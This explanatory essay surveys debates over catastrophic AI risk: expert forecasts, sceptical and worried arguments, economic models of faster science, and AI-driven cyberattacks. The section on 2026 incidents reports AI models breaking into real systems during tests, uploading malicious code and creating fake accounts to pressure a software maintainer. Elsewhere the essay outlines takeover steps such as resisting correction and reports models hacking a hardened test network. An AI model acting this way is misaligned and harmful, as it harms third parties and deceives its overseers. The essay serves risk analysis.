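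The best crux the participants found was whether independent evaluators would discover, by 2030, that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. It illustrates how informative the better questions were with a worried person who puts the risk at 25% and names an event with a one-in-five chance. If the event happens, that person's estimate falls to 6.2%, and if not, it rises to 29.7%. A sceptic at 1% names a different event, also with a one-in-five chance, that would raise their estimate to about 3.4%. The two estimates would end up close together only if both events occurred.

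### Forecasts and surveys since then

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030.

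| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

By these estimates, the risk over the century is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. Forecasters on both sides said this is because faster progress leaves less time for laws and society to adapt. So two people who agree about everything else can have very different values of p if one expects superhuman AI in 2030 and the other in 2060.

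The panel has been moving towards the faster view. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, experts and especially superforecasters raised their estimates of how much AI would change society by 2040. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel also forecast the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time it would take a skilled person. The median expert expected 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. In November METR, which runs the test, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the length of task that models can complete with 50% reliability was doubling about every 3.6 months.

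Surveys of larger groups are harder to interpret. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, half put the risk of a disaster on the scale of extinction at 5% or more. A minority with very high estimates pulled the average up to 14.4%. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, refused to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions were asked from the "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some asked respondents to assume someone would eventually build a machine better than humans at everything. Others who share his objection may also have declined.

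An open question gives a different impression. For *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, and existential threats were not the main answer. But somebody can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. That isn't an estimate of p either, since people may want a slowdown to protect jobs or elections.

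Experts can appear to disagree more than they do because surveys define "catastrophe" differently. A chart in Scribner's article shows experts giving a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030. The institute's panel gave at most a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2030. The two surveys asked different people, but much of the difference is probably because the institute only counted an event as a catastrophe if a tenth of humanity died. When the institute asked the panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion, the median expert gave a 62% chance by 2050.

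*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many AI experts know little about the central ideas of AI safety, and that those who know least are also the least worried. Studying the arguments may persuade people, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study them. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

### The case for doubting catastrophe

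Some sceptics reject numerical estimates of doom altogether. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls such an estimate "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that averaging many baseless estimates only produces another baseless estimate. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, she objects that forecasters have no past cases to go on. She also points out that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong.

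The record of failed predictions of extinction is weaker evidence against AI risk than it seems. Nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction, so every surviving civilisation will find that all such predictions have failed. The failures do show that people are prone to believe the end is near without good reason. But an argument about software has little else in common with a prophecy, and has to be judged on its own reasoning.

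Duncan accepts that the people who predicted powerful AI were right when most others thought they were cranks. But he thinks predicting that a technology will be powerful is different from predicting what it will do. In 1995 many people correctly predicted that the internet would be enormous, and some of them were just as confident that it would bring a golden age of informed democratic debate. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the Olympiad result as evidence of doom, and it applies equally to anyone who is confident that powerful AI will be harmless.

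Sceptics also distrust arguments with many steps, because the probabilities multiply. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual case for a takeover in roughly five steps: people fail to specify what they want from an AI; the AI adopts intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources; it improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence; it resists correction; and people cannot regain control. Someone who gives each step a 50% chance would put the chance of all five at about 3%.

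The multiplication is correct, but the result depends on the probability given to each step. At 80% per step, the total is 33%. Each probability should also assume that the earlier steps have happened. A superintelligence that wants to stay switched on would probably resist correction and probably succeed. If the first three steps have a 50% chance each and the last two have 90%, the total rises from 3% to 10%. Some steps may also be unnecessary, since AI could overtake people gradually without rewriting itself. To reach the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% in the 2023 study, the steps would have to average about 26% each. Long chains are therefore a good reason to doubt people who are 95% sure of doom, but they don't bring the risk close to zero unless several steps are unlikely in themselves.

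Another argument relies on Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI will spread slowly, leaving society time to notice problems. The argument is persuasive for harms from using AI in hospitals or banks, but slow adoption offers less protection from a system that escapes from a laboratory before anyone has bought it.

Shendruk suspects that somebody profits whenever AI insiders warn of extinction, because the warnings draw attention away from harms such as deepfake fraud. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction has increased investment in AI. They think it more likely that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the worry about extinction. Shendruk's complaint also has less force against d/acc than against a programme concerned only with superintelligence, because better defences against fraud would help the victims Shendruk has in mind.

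### The case for fear

In the 2023 study, the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on new continents. On the second view, the lack of any precedent for machines smarter than people is not reassuring, because the closest parallel went badly for the less intelligent species.

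The comparison shows that a more intelligent species can destroy others without hating them, since humans wanted meat and land. But it helps little in estimating how likely AI is to do the same, because it concerns a single intelligent species, and plenty of animals, such as rats, have done well alongside it. The mammoths also had no part in designing humans, whereas developers choose how to train and test an AI and can withdraw it. The comparison is alarming only if AI systems come to have goals that conflict with human survival, and whether they will is one of the main points on which the two groups disagreed. The analogy assumes that they will, so settling the question requires looking at how AI systems behave.

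### The break-ins of 2026

In 2023 the sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would shift their views, but that theoretical arguments did not. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to conceal the behaviour.

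A fifth case came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In a July test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute reported no resulting harm. It then replayed the scenario. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although it often described such an attack as harmful when testers asked it separately.

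A sceptic can read all this as recklessness by the testers, who had asked the models to hack, told them that nothing was real and left a connection open by mistake. The models pursued their assigned task and showed no sign of a secret aim, and the obvious remedy is to disconnect the test computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Scribner cites, had concluded that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control.

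Someone who fears a takeover can read the same events as an early loss of control, because the models went beyond the limits their developers intended and the developers' containment failed. The fake accounts are harder to excuse as a misunderstanding, since they were meant to deceive a person. Anthropic itself called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

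The replay is the best evidence for the second reading because it tested the excuse that the model thought nobody would be hurt. It doesn't fully rule out that excuse, because the replay was itself a test, and a model that disbelieved the testers may have had good reason to. Newer Claude models attacked less in the same scenario but said more often that they were being tested, so they may have better aims or may be better at recognising tests. None of the five cases showed a model copying itself and evading shutdown, the discovery that the participants in 2023 had chosen as their best crux.

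### How far the same evidence should move people

People can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far such incidents should change their estimate of the probability that the danger is real. They first convert that probability into odds by dividing it by the probability that the danger is not real, so 20% becomes 20/80, or 0.25. They then multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the danger were real than if it were not, and convert the result back into a probability.

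Suppose one person starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that AI is truly dangerous, and another thinks there is a 20% chance. Either might read the break-ins as an early loss of control and judge such events three times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't. That ratio might be only 1.2 if they put the break-ins down to careless testing, which would produce them whether or not AI is dangerous.

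| Starting estimate | Evidence 3 times likelier if the danger is real | Evidence 1.2 times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 43% | 23% |

Even if the two people agree that the ratio is 3, the sceptic ends up far below where the other person began. The gap between them grows from 19 percentage points to 40, although neither has made a mistake. If the sceptic also judges the evidence to be weaker, the gap is nearly 42 points. This helps to explain how both sides could follow the same news in 2026 and become more convinced that the other was unreasonable.

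Enough evidence would change the sceptic's mind. Three independent pieces, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise a probability of 1% to about 21%. With a ratio of 1.2, the same rise would take eighteen pieces. These figures assume that the pieces are independent. Four break-ins by one company's models, in the same kind of faulty test, are much weaker evidence than four unrelated discoveries. Evidence of safety counts too. The worried participants in 2023 said they would be less afraid if years of progress passed without AI learning to copy itself and resist shutdown.

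### Who has to prove what

When evidence can't settle a dispute, people often argue about who should have to prove their case. An accelerationist may say that anyone who wants to restrict a technology must first show it is dangerous. A campaigner for a pause may reply that developers should have to show their systems are safe, as drug companies do. Nobody can show conclusively that a technology will cause an event that has never happened, or show that a superintelligence is safe before it exists, so the first rule would always let development continue and the second would always stop it.

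A fairer approach is to ask for more proof where a mistake would cost more. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and that each of two policies would avert a tenth of the expected loss. One is a precaution, such as better air filters and vaccine research, which costs $10 billion more than its ordinary benefits are worth. The other is a prohibition on advanced AI, which costs $1 trillion in lost growth and medical advances. The precaution is then worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1%, and the prohibition if it is above 10%. Someone who puts the probability at 1% and someone who puts it at 20% should both support the precaution but disagree about the prohibition. The break-ins would not change this, because a sceptic who raised their estimate from 1% to 3% would still be well below 10%.

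Several of the sceptics in the 2023 study reasoned similarly. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to depend on whether the chance of most of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. The second view is about right for cheap defences but goes too far for a costly ban.

Some proposals fall between a precaution and a prohibition. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research, but not to slow anything yet. They argued that companies and countries under competitive pressure can't slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow down together.

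Developing such tools would be a small burden compared with a ban, so it should require less proof. But it should require more proof than an air filter does, because a government could later use the tools to impose a slowdown based on weak evidence, or use them against a company it disliked.

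## Economic models of faster science and catastrophic risk

A slowdown would delay medicines as well as weapons. Economists have tried to work out which delay matters more, usually by asking whether science or technology as a whole should move faster. That is a slightly different question from the one d/acc raises, which is mainly about which technologies to speed up. But their models show when speed alone makes people safer.

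### What a year of science is worth

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) compares the world as it is with one in which science stops for a year. Clancy, a research fellow at the funder Open Philanthropy, worries mainly about biology. He supposes that small groups will at some point be able to engineer deadly viruses, and that everyone will then face an extra risk of death each year, in a period he calls the "time of perils". In his model, an extra year of science makes this period start a year sooner.

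Clancy explains the trade-off by imagining a parent whose child is born as this period begins. Delaying the period by a year would spare the child a year of extra risk. If the child died, the grandchild would never exist, so the expected loss from an extra year of science is the yearly risk multiplied by two lives. The benefit goes to the grandchild, because discoveries take decades to reach most people. Clancy estimates that a year of science makes the grandchild's life about 0.125% better through higher income and 0.261% better through longer life, or 0.39% in total. The extra year is worthwhile if the yearly risk is below half of that, about 0.2%.

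The full model covers everyone on Earth. Clancy allows 20 years for a discovery to become a technology and another 54 for the technology to reach the average person. He values a year of healthy life as much as a one-year, 1% rise in income for 200 people. He also gives less weight to the distant future, because he assumes a 2% chance each year of an upheaval, such as transformative AI, after which past trends would no longer be a guide to the future. With these assumptions, the break-even risk falls to 0.13–0.15% a year. The lower figure is close to the share of humanity that Covid killed in 2021.

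Clancy uses forecasts from the 2022 tournament to estimate the actual risk. The table gives his results under the more realistic of his two models of health. The last column shows how many dollars given to a person earning $50,000 would do as much good as one dollar spent on science.

| Whose forecast | Extra yearly risk of death | Value of $1 of science |
|---|---|---|
| No new danger | 0 | $69 |
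| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | $68 |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.0385% | $48 |
| Break-even | 0.1315% | $0 |

Science is well worth its dangers on either forecast, although the experts' figure wipes out almost a third of its value.

### When a pandemic could end civilisation

The verdict is much less certain if an engineered virus could kill everyone. Clancy infers from the forecasts that the time of perils would add a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 625,000 according to superforecasters and 1 in 4,375 according to experts. Compared with this risk, the benefits of a year of science are small in his model, equal to about 11 days of the whole world's present wellbeing on the superforecasters' figures and 8 days on the experts'.

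On the superforecasters' forecast, gaining 11 days is worth a 1 in 625,000 chance of losing the future only if the future is worth less than about 19,000 years of the world's present wellbeing. The limit falls to about 95 years on the experts' forecast. Someone who expects humanity to flourish for another thousand years should therefore welcome faster science if the superforecasters are right and oppose it if the experts are. Clancy's simpler model of health raises the limits to about 91,000 and 470 years, which changes neither conclusion.

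Clancy thinks there is a 75% chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of extinction. Those most worried about AI were more pessimistic even about natural catastrophes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes (0.14%, against 0.01% among the least worried). He also cites an older exercise in which experts' middle estimates added up to 2.75 biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, when apparently one took place. This is weak evidence, because even if 2.75 were the right expectation, there would be about a one-in-four chance of one attack or none.

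Even if the experts are right, faster science might not add to the danger. The necessary discoveries may already be published, with only AI needed to make them usable, or faster science might produce protection soon enough to shorten the time of perils. Clancy gives each possibility a 50% chance, which leaves about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk. He accepts that even so small a chance could outweigh the benefits if the loss were large enough, but he distrusts a model applied so far beyond experience.

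Clancy advises pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate goals, much as a government can subsidise renewable energy without trying to shrink the economy. This is close to d/acc. It assumes that people can tell useful research from harmful research. Clancy quotes a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann, who doubted this. Von Neumann thought useful and harmful techniques were too entangled for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs", and that secrecy lasts perhaps five years. Clancy replies that a few years' head start could be very valuable if AI is about to transform the world.

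One of his calculations shows how much protection would be enough. With a 2% yearly chance of an upheaval, the time of perils lasts 50 years on average, so starting it a year early increases the total extinction risk by about 2%. Better science would offset this increase if it also made each year about 2% less dangerous. An ordinary year of science reduces ordinary mortality by only about 0.26%, so general progress would probably fall short, though a programme aimed at pandemics might be enough.

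### How far attackers lag behind

In an appendix, Clancy gives a reason faster science might favour defenders. New technologies are expensive at first, so governments and large companies get them before anyone else. People who want to commit mass murder usually work in small groups, because few others will join them.

Suppose large organisations have A technological capabilities, and that this number grows at a rate g each year. Small groups have whatever the large organisations had T years ago, which is A/(1 + g)ᵀ. A share s of all capabilities helps defenders and a share o helps attackers. If only large organisations defend and only small groups attack, the ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities is

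sA ÷ [oA/(1 + g)ᵀ] = (s/o) × (1 + g)ᵀ

This rises with g, so faster science helps defenders even if most discoveries are dangerous.

AI could narrow the gap by teaching small groups what only specialists used to know, especially if anyone can download a capable model. If it gives them a share x of the capabilities they lack, they have A/(1 + g)ᵀ plus x times the difference between that and A. The ratio becomes

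s / (o × [(1 − x)/(1 + g)ᵀ + x])

Clancy's paper has 1 in place of the final x. This must be a slip, since the formula should reduce to the simpler one when x is zero. The next table shows the ratio for a lag of ten years, in multiples of s/o.

| Share of the gap AI closes (x) | Science grows 2% a year | Science grows 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.22 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

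If AI closes the whole gap, faster science no longer helps defenders, but changing the direction of research still does, because a 10% increase in s/o raises every figure in the table by 10%.

The formula gives every capability equal weight, but a single contagious virus could matter more than a hundred defensive inventions. It also assumes that large organisations never attack, although the Soviet Union ran an enormous biological weapons programme. Finally, the growth rate has to stay higher for defenders to keep their advantage, because a one-off burst of discovery helps them only until the small groups catch up.

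### Danger from a state, danger from a transition

State risk comes from remaining in a dangerous situation, such as a world with nuclear weapons, and builds up year after year. Transition risk, or step risk, comes from a particular event. McAleese's main example is the creation of the first superintelligence, when the danger would rise sharply and then largely stop accumulating. People who disagree about the speed of technological progress often have different kinds of risk in mind.

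*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with state risk, which is danger that depends only on how advanced technology is. Under this kind of risk, faster progress means less time at each dangerous level. With a danger of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 100 years is e^(−0.001 × 100), or 90.5%. If people pass through the same levels in 50 years, the chance is 95.1%. Standing still is the worst choice, because any constant yearly danger eventually makes catastrophe almost certain.

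The result fails if the danger comes from the steps themselves. Suppose progress takes 100 steps, each with a 0.1% chance of disaster. Taking them twice as fast doesn't change the total risk. If haste makes each step more dangerous, for instance because laboratories skip tests, going faster increases the total risk.

| Source of the danger | Survival if progress takes 100 years | Survival if it takes 50 years |
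|---|---|---|
| Each year at a dangerous level | 90.5% | 95.1% |
| Each step, whatever the speed | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Each step, with double the danger at double the speed | 90.5% | 81.9% |

The real world probably has both kinds of risk. If state risk is inversely proportional to speed and transition risk is proportional to it, total risk is lowest when the two are equal. Someone who thinks transition risk is now a quarter of state risk should want to double the speed, while someone who thinks it is four times as large should want to halve it. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high". The business newsletter 2PM, in *Strategy* (2026), goes further and tells executives that risk "is outrun", but that is true only where state risk is larger than transition risk.

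Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that growth makes people more willing to pay for safety, because as they get richer, an extra purchase means less to them and they have more to lose. In their model, the danger is proportional to A^α × c^β, where A is the most a society could consume, c is the share of A that it does consume, and β is larger than α. For example, if α = 1 and β = 2, and A doubles while people spend the entire gain on safety, then c halves and the danger is multiplied by 2 × ¼ = ½. Risk could therefore rise while a society is fairly poor and fall once it is rich.

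According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected to an earlier draft of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper on the grounds that technology, rather than consumption, drives the worst risks. In the 2024 version, technology can raise the danger directly, which answers this objection. A commenter in a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, raised one that is harder to answer: countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow that extreme policy failures could make faster growth more dangerous, and an arms race looks like such a failure.

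Technology can also advance too quickly for safety measures that need time. In one of their examples, the danger is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is the number of years from now, so protection improves over time regardless of technology. If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, the danger adds up to 2 over all future time, which leaves a 13.5% chance of lasting survival. If A grows in proportion to 1 + t or faster, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Supporters of an AI pause believe the world is in roughly this position, with safety research unable to keep up.

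### How much to spend and how long to wait

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) values reductions in AI risk the way governments value improvements in road safety. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per head. Jones calculates that spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI could be justified if that risk would materialise within two decades. In most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1% is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. In the United States, 1% of GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, about 300 times what OpenAI committed to cyber defence in September 2026.

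The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. If the spending removed only a tenth of the risk, the justified amount would fall from 5% of GDP to 0.5%. Jones compares his figures with Covid, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. That shows how much a frightened public will sacrifice, but people facing Covid knew that staying at home would help, and nobody has comparable evidence that spending would reduce the risk from superintelligence.

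Economists also have to decide how much wellbeing growth adds. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner tolerates substantial extinction risk for AI-driven growth if each doubling of income adds at least as much wellbeing as the one before, but very little risk if each doubling adds less, however fast AI makes the economy grow. Clancy assumes every doubling adds the same amount, which is on the boundary between these two cases.

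In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) measures the benefit of superintelligence in years of life. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal illness, since everyone alive today will otherwise die of something. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would hold death rates at those of healthy 20-year-olds, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then lengthens the average life if (1 − q) × 1,400 is more than 40, where q is the probability that the launch kills everyone. This is true for any q below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

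That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves over time, it is often better to wait, but usually less than ten years. He suggests moving quickly to highly capable AI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully.

His impatience comes mostly from counting only people who are already alive. If they have 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of them die each year. Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone. Waiting a year improves their prospects only if it lowers that risk below about 18%. For someone who cares only about human survival, and who puts other extinction risks at 0.1% a year, a fall to 19.9% is enough to justify waiting. If a year of safety research removes one percentage point, as McAleese guessed, the risk falls to 19%, so someone who counts only living people should launch immediately and someone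 who cares only about human survival should wait.

Bostrom says in a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had planned to analyse the second perspective too but set it aside. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds the paper's accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and among the people whose lives acceleration is meant to extend, but he fears the race to superintelligence will kill him before he is 65.

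If ordinary medicine halved the death rate, waiting a year would be worthwhile if it lowered the launch risk from 20% to about 19%. Vaccines and cleaner air would therefore make waiting slightly easier to justify, as well as saving lives directly. Safer AI could make people less willing to wait. According to *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, people who care mostly about their own survival should accept larger gambles than humanity as a whole should, so giving them better safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk.

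### Two companies choosing their speed

Bostrom's model has a single decision-maker, whereas AI companies have rivals. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can each develop AI at any speed from zero to a maximum. Safety advances at a fixed rate below that maximum. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This is a state risk, so it continues during a pause until safety catches up.

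In an invented example, profits grow by 20% a year if both companies race and by 10% if both keep pace with safety. Racing adds ten percentage points of growth, so keeping pace with safety is more profitable only if racing carries a yearly disaster risk of more than about 10%. Below that level, both companies race. At intermediate risks, either racing or keeping pace can persist, because each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. When the risk is high enough, racing is less profitable even if the other company races.

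Companies can therefore restrain themselves without a government. But in this example they count their lost profits and not the deaths, so they start only at a level of danger that almost nobody else would accept. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that cared about the wider harm would find pacing easier. Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a company that hides its progress can build up a lead before its rival responds.

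Faster safety progress makes pacing more attractive to companies because they give up less by waiting. If profits grew by 15% a year under pacing instead of 10%, the level of risk at which pacing becomes more profitable would fall from 10% to 5%. Protection can therefore change how fast companies choose to go, which is a point in favour of d/acc that Buterin's argument does not rely on. However, faster safety progress never entirely removes the possibility of a race.

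### Defence as a choice

Nobody in Fudenberg and Koh's model can pay to make safety advance faster. Safety in Bostrom's model improves with time, and Clancy keeps the shares of defensive and offensive discoveries fixed. Jones's model and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model do let people buy safety, but as a single good with an assumed effect. None of these models includes a choice between vaccines and software repairs, or attackers who switch to whatever remains undefended. They also leave out who controls the defences, so they cannot be used to test Buterin's claim that protection should work without a central authority.

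Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge part of this. They write that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research would.

In their framework, a defence that halves the danger of each year raises survival over a century from 90.5% to 95.1%, the same gain as doubling the speed of science. If the danger comes from each step of progress instead, a defence that halves it has the same effect, but doubling the speed achieves nothing or makes matters worse. Someone who is unsure which kind of risk dominates therefore has a better reason to invest in defence than in speed, provided that such a defence exists. Engineers cannot yet test whether any defence would work against a superintelligence, as they can test an air filter against a virus.

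## If the danger is people misusing AI: software security and pandemics

AI might stay under human direction but give criminals, terrorists and hostile governments new powers. They would still have to get into a computer, or make a pathogen that spreads from person to person, and engineers can test how well a defence stops them. Software security and protection against pandemics are the areas of d/acc with the most evidence, although some of it is less favourable than Buterin hoped.

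### Why defenders might win in software

Many security professionals think that true security is unattainable, and that the best anyone can do is fix flaws quickly and deter attackers by keeping a private stock of flaws to use against them. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin disagrees, because developers can run AI bug-finders on their own code before they release it.

He supports this with a chart in which bugs per thousand lines of code fall over time. The chart is weak evidence because it comes from a survey by an AI research tool and assumes that programmers use the best security techniques, which many don't. Programs also keep getting longer. If bugs per line halve while a program triples in length, it ends up with 50% more bugs.

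His better argument relies on formal verification, in which a programmer writes a specification, such as "no transfer can create money", and then a mathematical proof that the code always satisfies it. A small program checks every step of the proof. The proof covers all possible inputs, whereas ordinary testing tries only a sample.

This used to take far too much work for most software. In 2009 Australian researchers finished verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. It had only about 8,700 lines of code, but the proof ran to some 200,000 lines and took around 20 person-years. AI could make proofs much less work, and nobody has to trust the AI, because the checker rejects any proof that contains a mistake. *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026) covers this in a conversation with Leo de Moura, who created the proof language Lean. *Full-stack verification is the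 new trend* (Fonseca) describes how an AI agent from the company Harmonic fixed bugs in a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, and proved that a faster version of the code was equivalent to the original.

A proof doesn't protect against anything the specification leaves out, a limit that MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin* (2026) also mentions. A programmer might prove that a digital wallet never pays out more than it holds, but forget to specify that only the owner can order a payment. A thief could then empty the wallet without contradicting the proof. The industrial equipment that worries Duncan has this problem in an extreme form, because a device that obeys anyone who can reach it is working as its designers specified.

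Buterin proposes verifying a small core that guards whatever matters most and isolating the rest of the program in sandboxes, where a bug can do less harm. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future* describes this design. Buterin also wants chips that people can check for correctness, since a sabotaged chip can compromise even a perfect program. The plan is convincing for new, critical code written by people who care about security, but hospitals and water companies run a lot of old code that nobody intends to rewrite.

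### An AI attack on a hardened network

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated network for an imaginary company that does sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network was better protected than earlier test networks and, unlike them, had no weak route deliberately left for models to find.

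Two OpenAI models broke into it anyway, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of the runs it completed, at $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), both Astra models formed and tested their own ideas about how to get in and built tools to do it, which AISI had not seen in its networks before. With only 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could still be about 78%, but even that would be worrying at $168 a run.

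The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The network had automatic controls but no security staff, so nobody could notice the models and lock them out. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after first breaking into the network. The lack of staff matters most for judging defence, because detecting intruders is a large part of what defenders do. A bank with a security team working all night has less reason to worry about this result than a small firm whose only technician works during the day.

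AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which the public can't do. That protection will last only until somebody publishes an open-weight model of similar ability. In 2025 open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in AISI's tests, and AISI says the gap had narrowed by early 2026. It cautioned that open-weight developers might not match the most recent jumps in ability as quickly. If they catch up within six months, criminals could download something like GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of 2027.

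Progress up to this point had been very fast. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's earlier, small and weakly defended network, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts. AISI measures progress by the length of cyber task, in human working time, that models complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models were ahead of that trend too.

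*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by Irregular, used real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 39% on tasks the testers had rated hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any task in the top tier, so some real systems were still too hard for a model that had beaten Zero Energy every time.

Britain's NCSC responded on the same day as AISI's announcement with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install software fixes within hours. Most organisations would find it very hard to install fixes that quickly.

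### Project Glasswing and the backlog of repairs

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing so that selected companies and software maintainers could use its Mythos Preview model to look for flaws in important programs before attackers had anything as good. Over a few weeks the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic said the model had also worked out how to exploit many of them.

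By 22 May about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the new limit as how fast people can verify, disclose and repair what AI finds. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Anthropic had reported 1,596 of the flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, who had confirmed repairs to 97 of those flaws, or about 6%.

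If maintainers had continued to repair 97 flaws a month, and attackers had obtained an equally good bug-finder after six months, maintainers would have repaired a little over a third of the 1,596 flaws by then. Repairing all of them in that time would have required nearly three times the speed, even if nobody found any more.

Six per cent is probably too pessimistic for software in general. It dates from the project's first weeks, covers only open-source projects, and counts only confirmed repairs. Maintainers can also speed up. The Linux kernel project alone repaired more than a thousand flaws in October, according to a speech by the head of the NCSC that Martin (2026) reported in advance in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic also promised to shift its support from finding flaws towards disclosing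 and repairing them.

Users still have to install the repairs. A published repair can even help attackers at first, because they can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. AI makes that comparison faster. So repairing a flaw within a day does little to protect a factory that updates its computers once a year.

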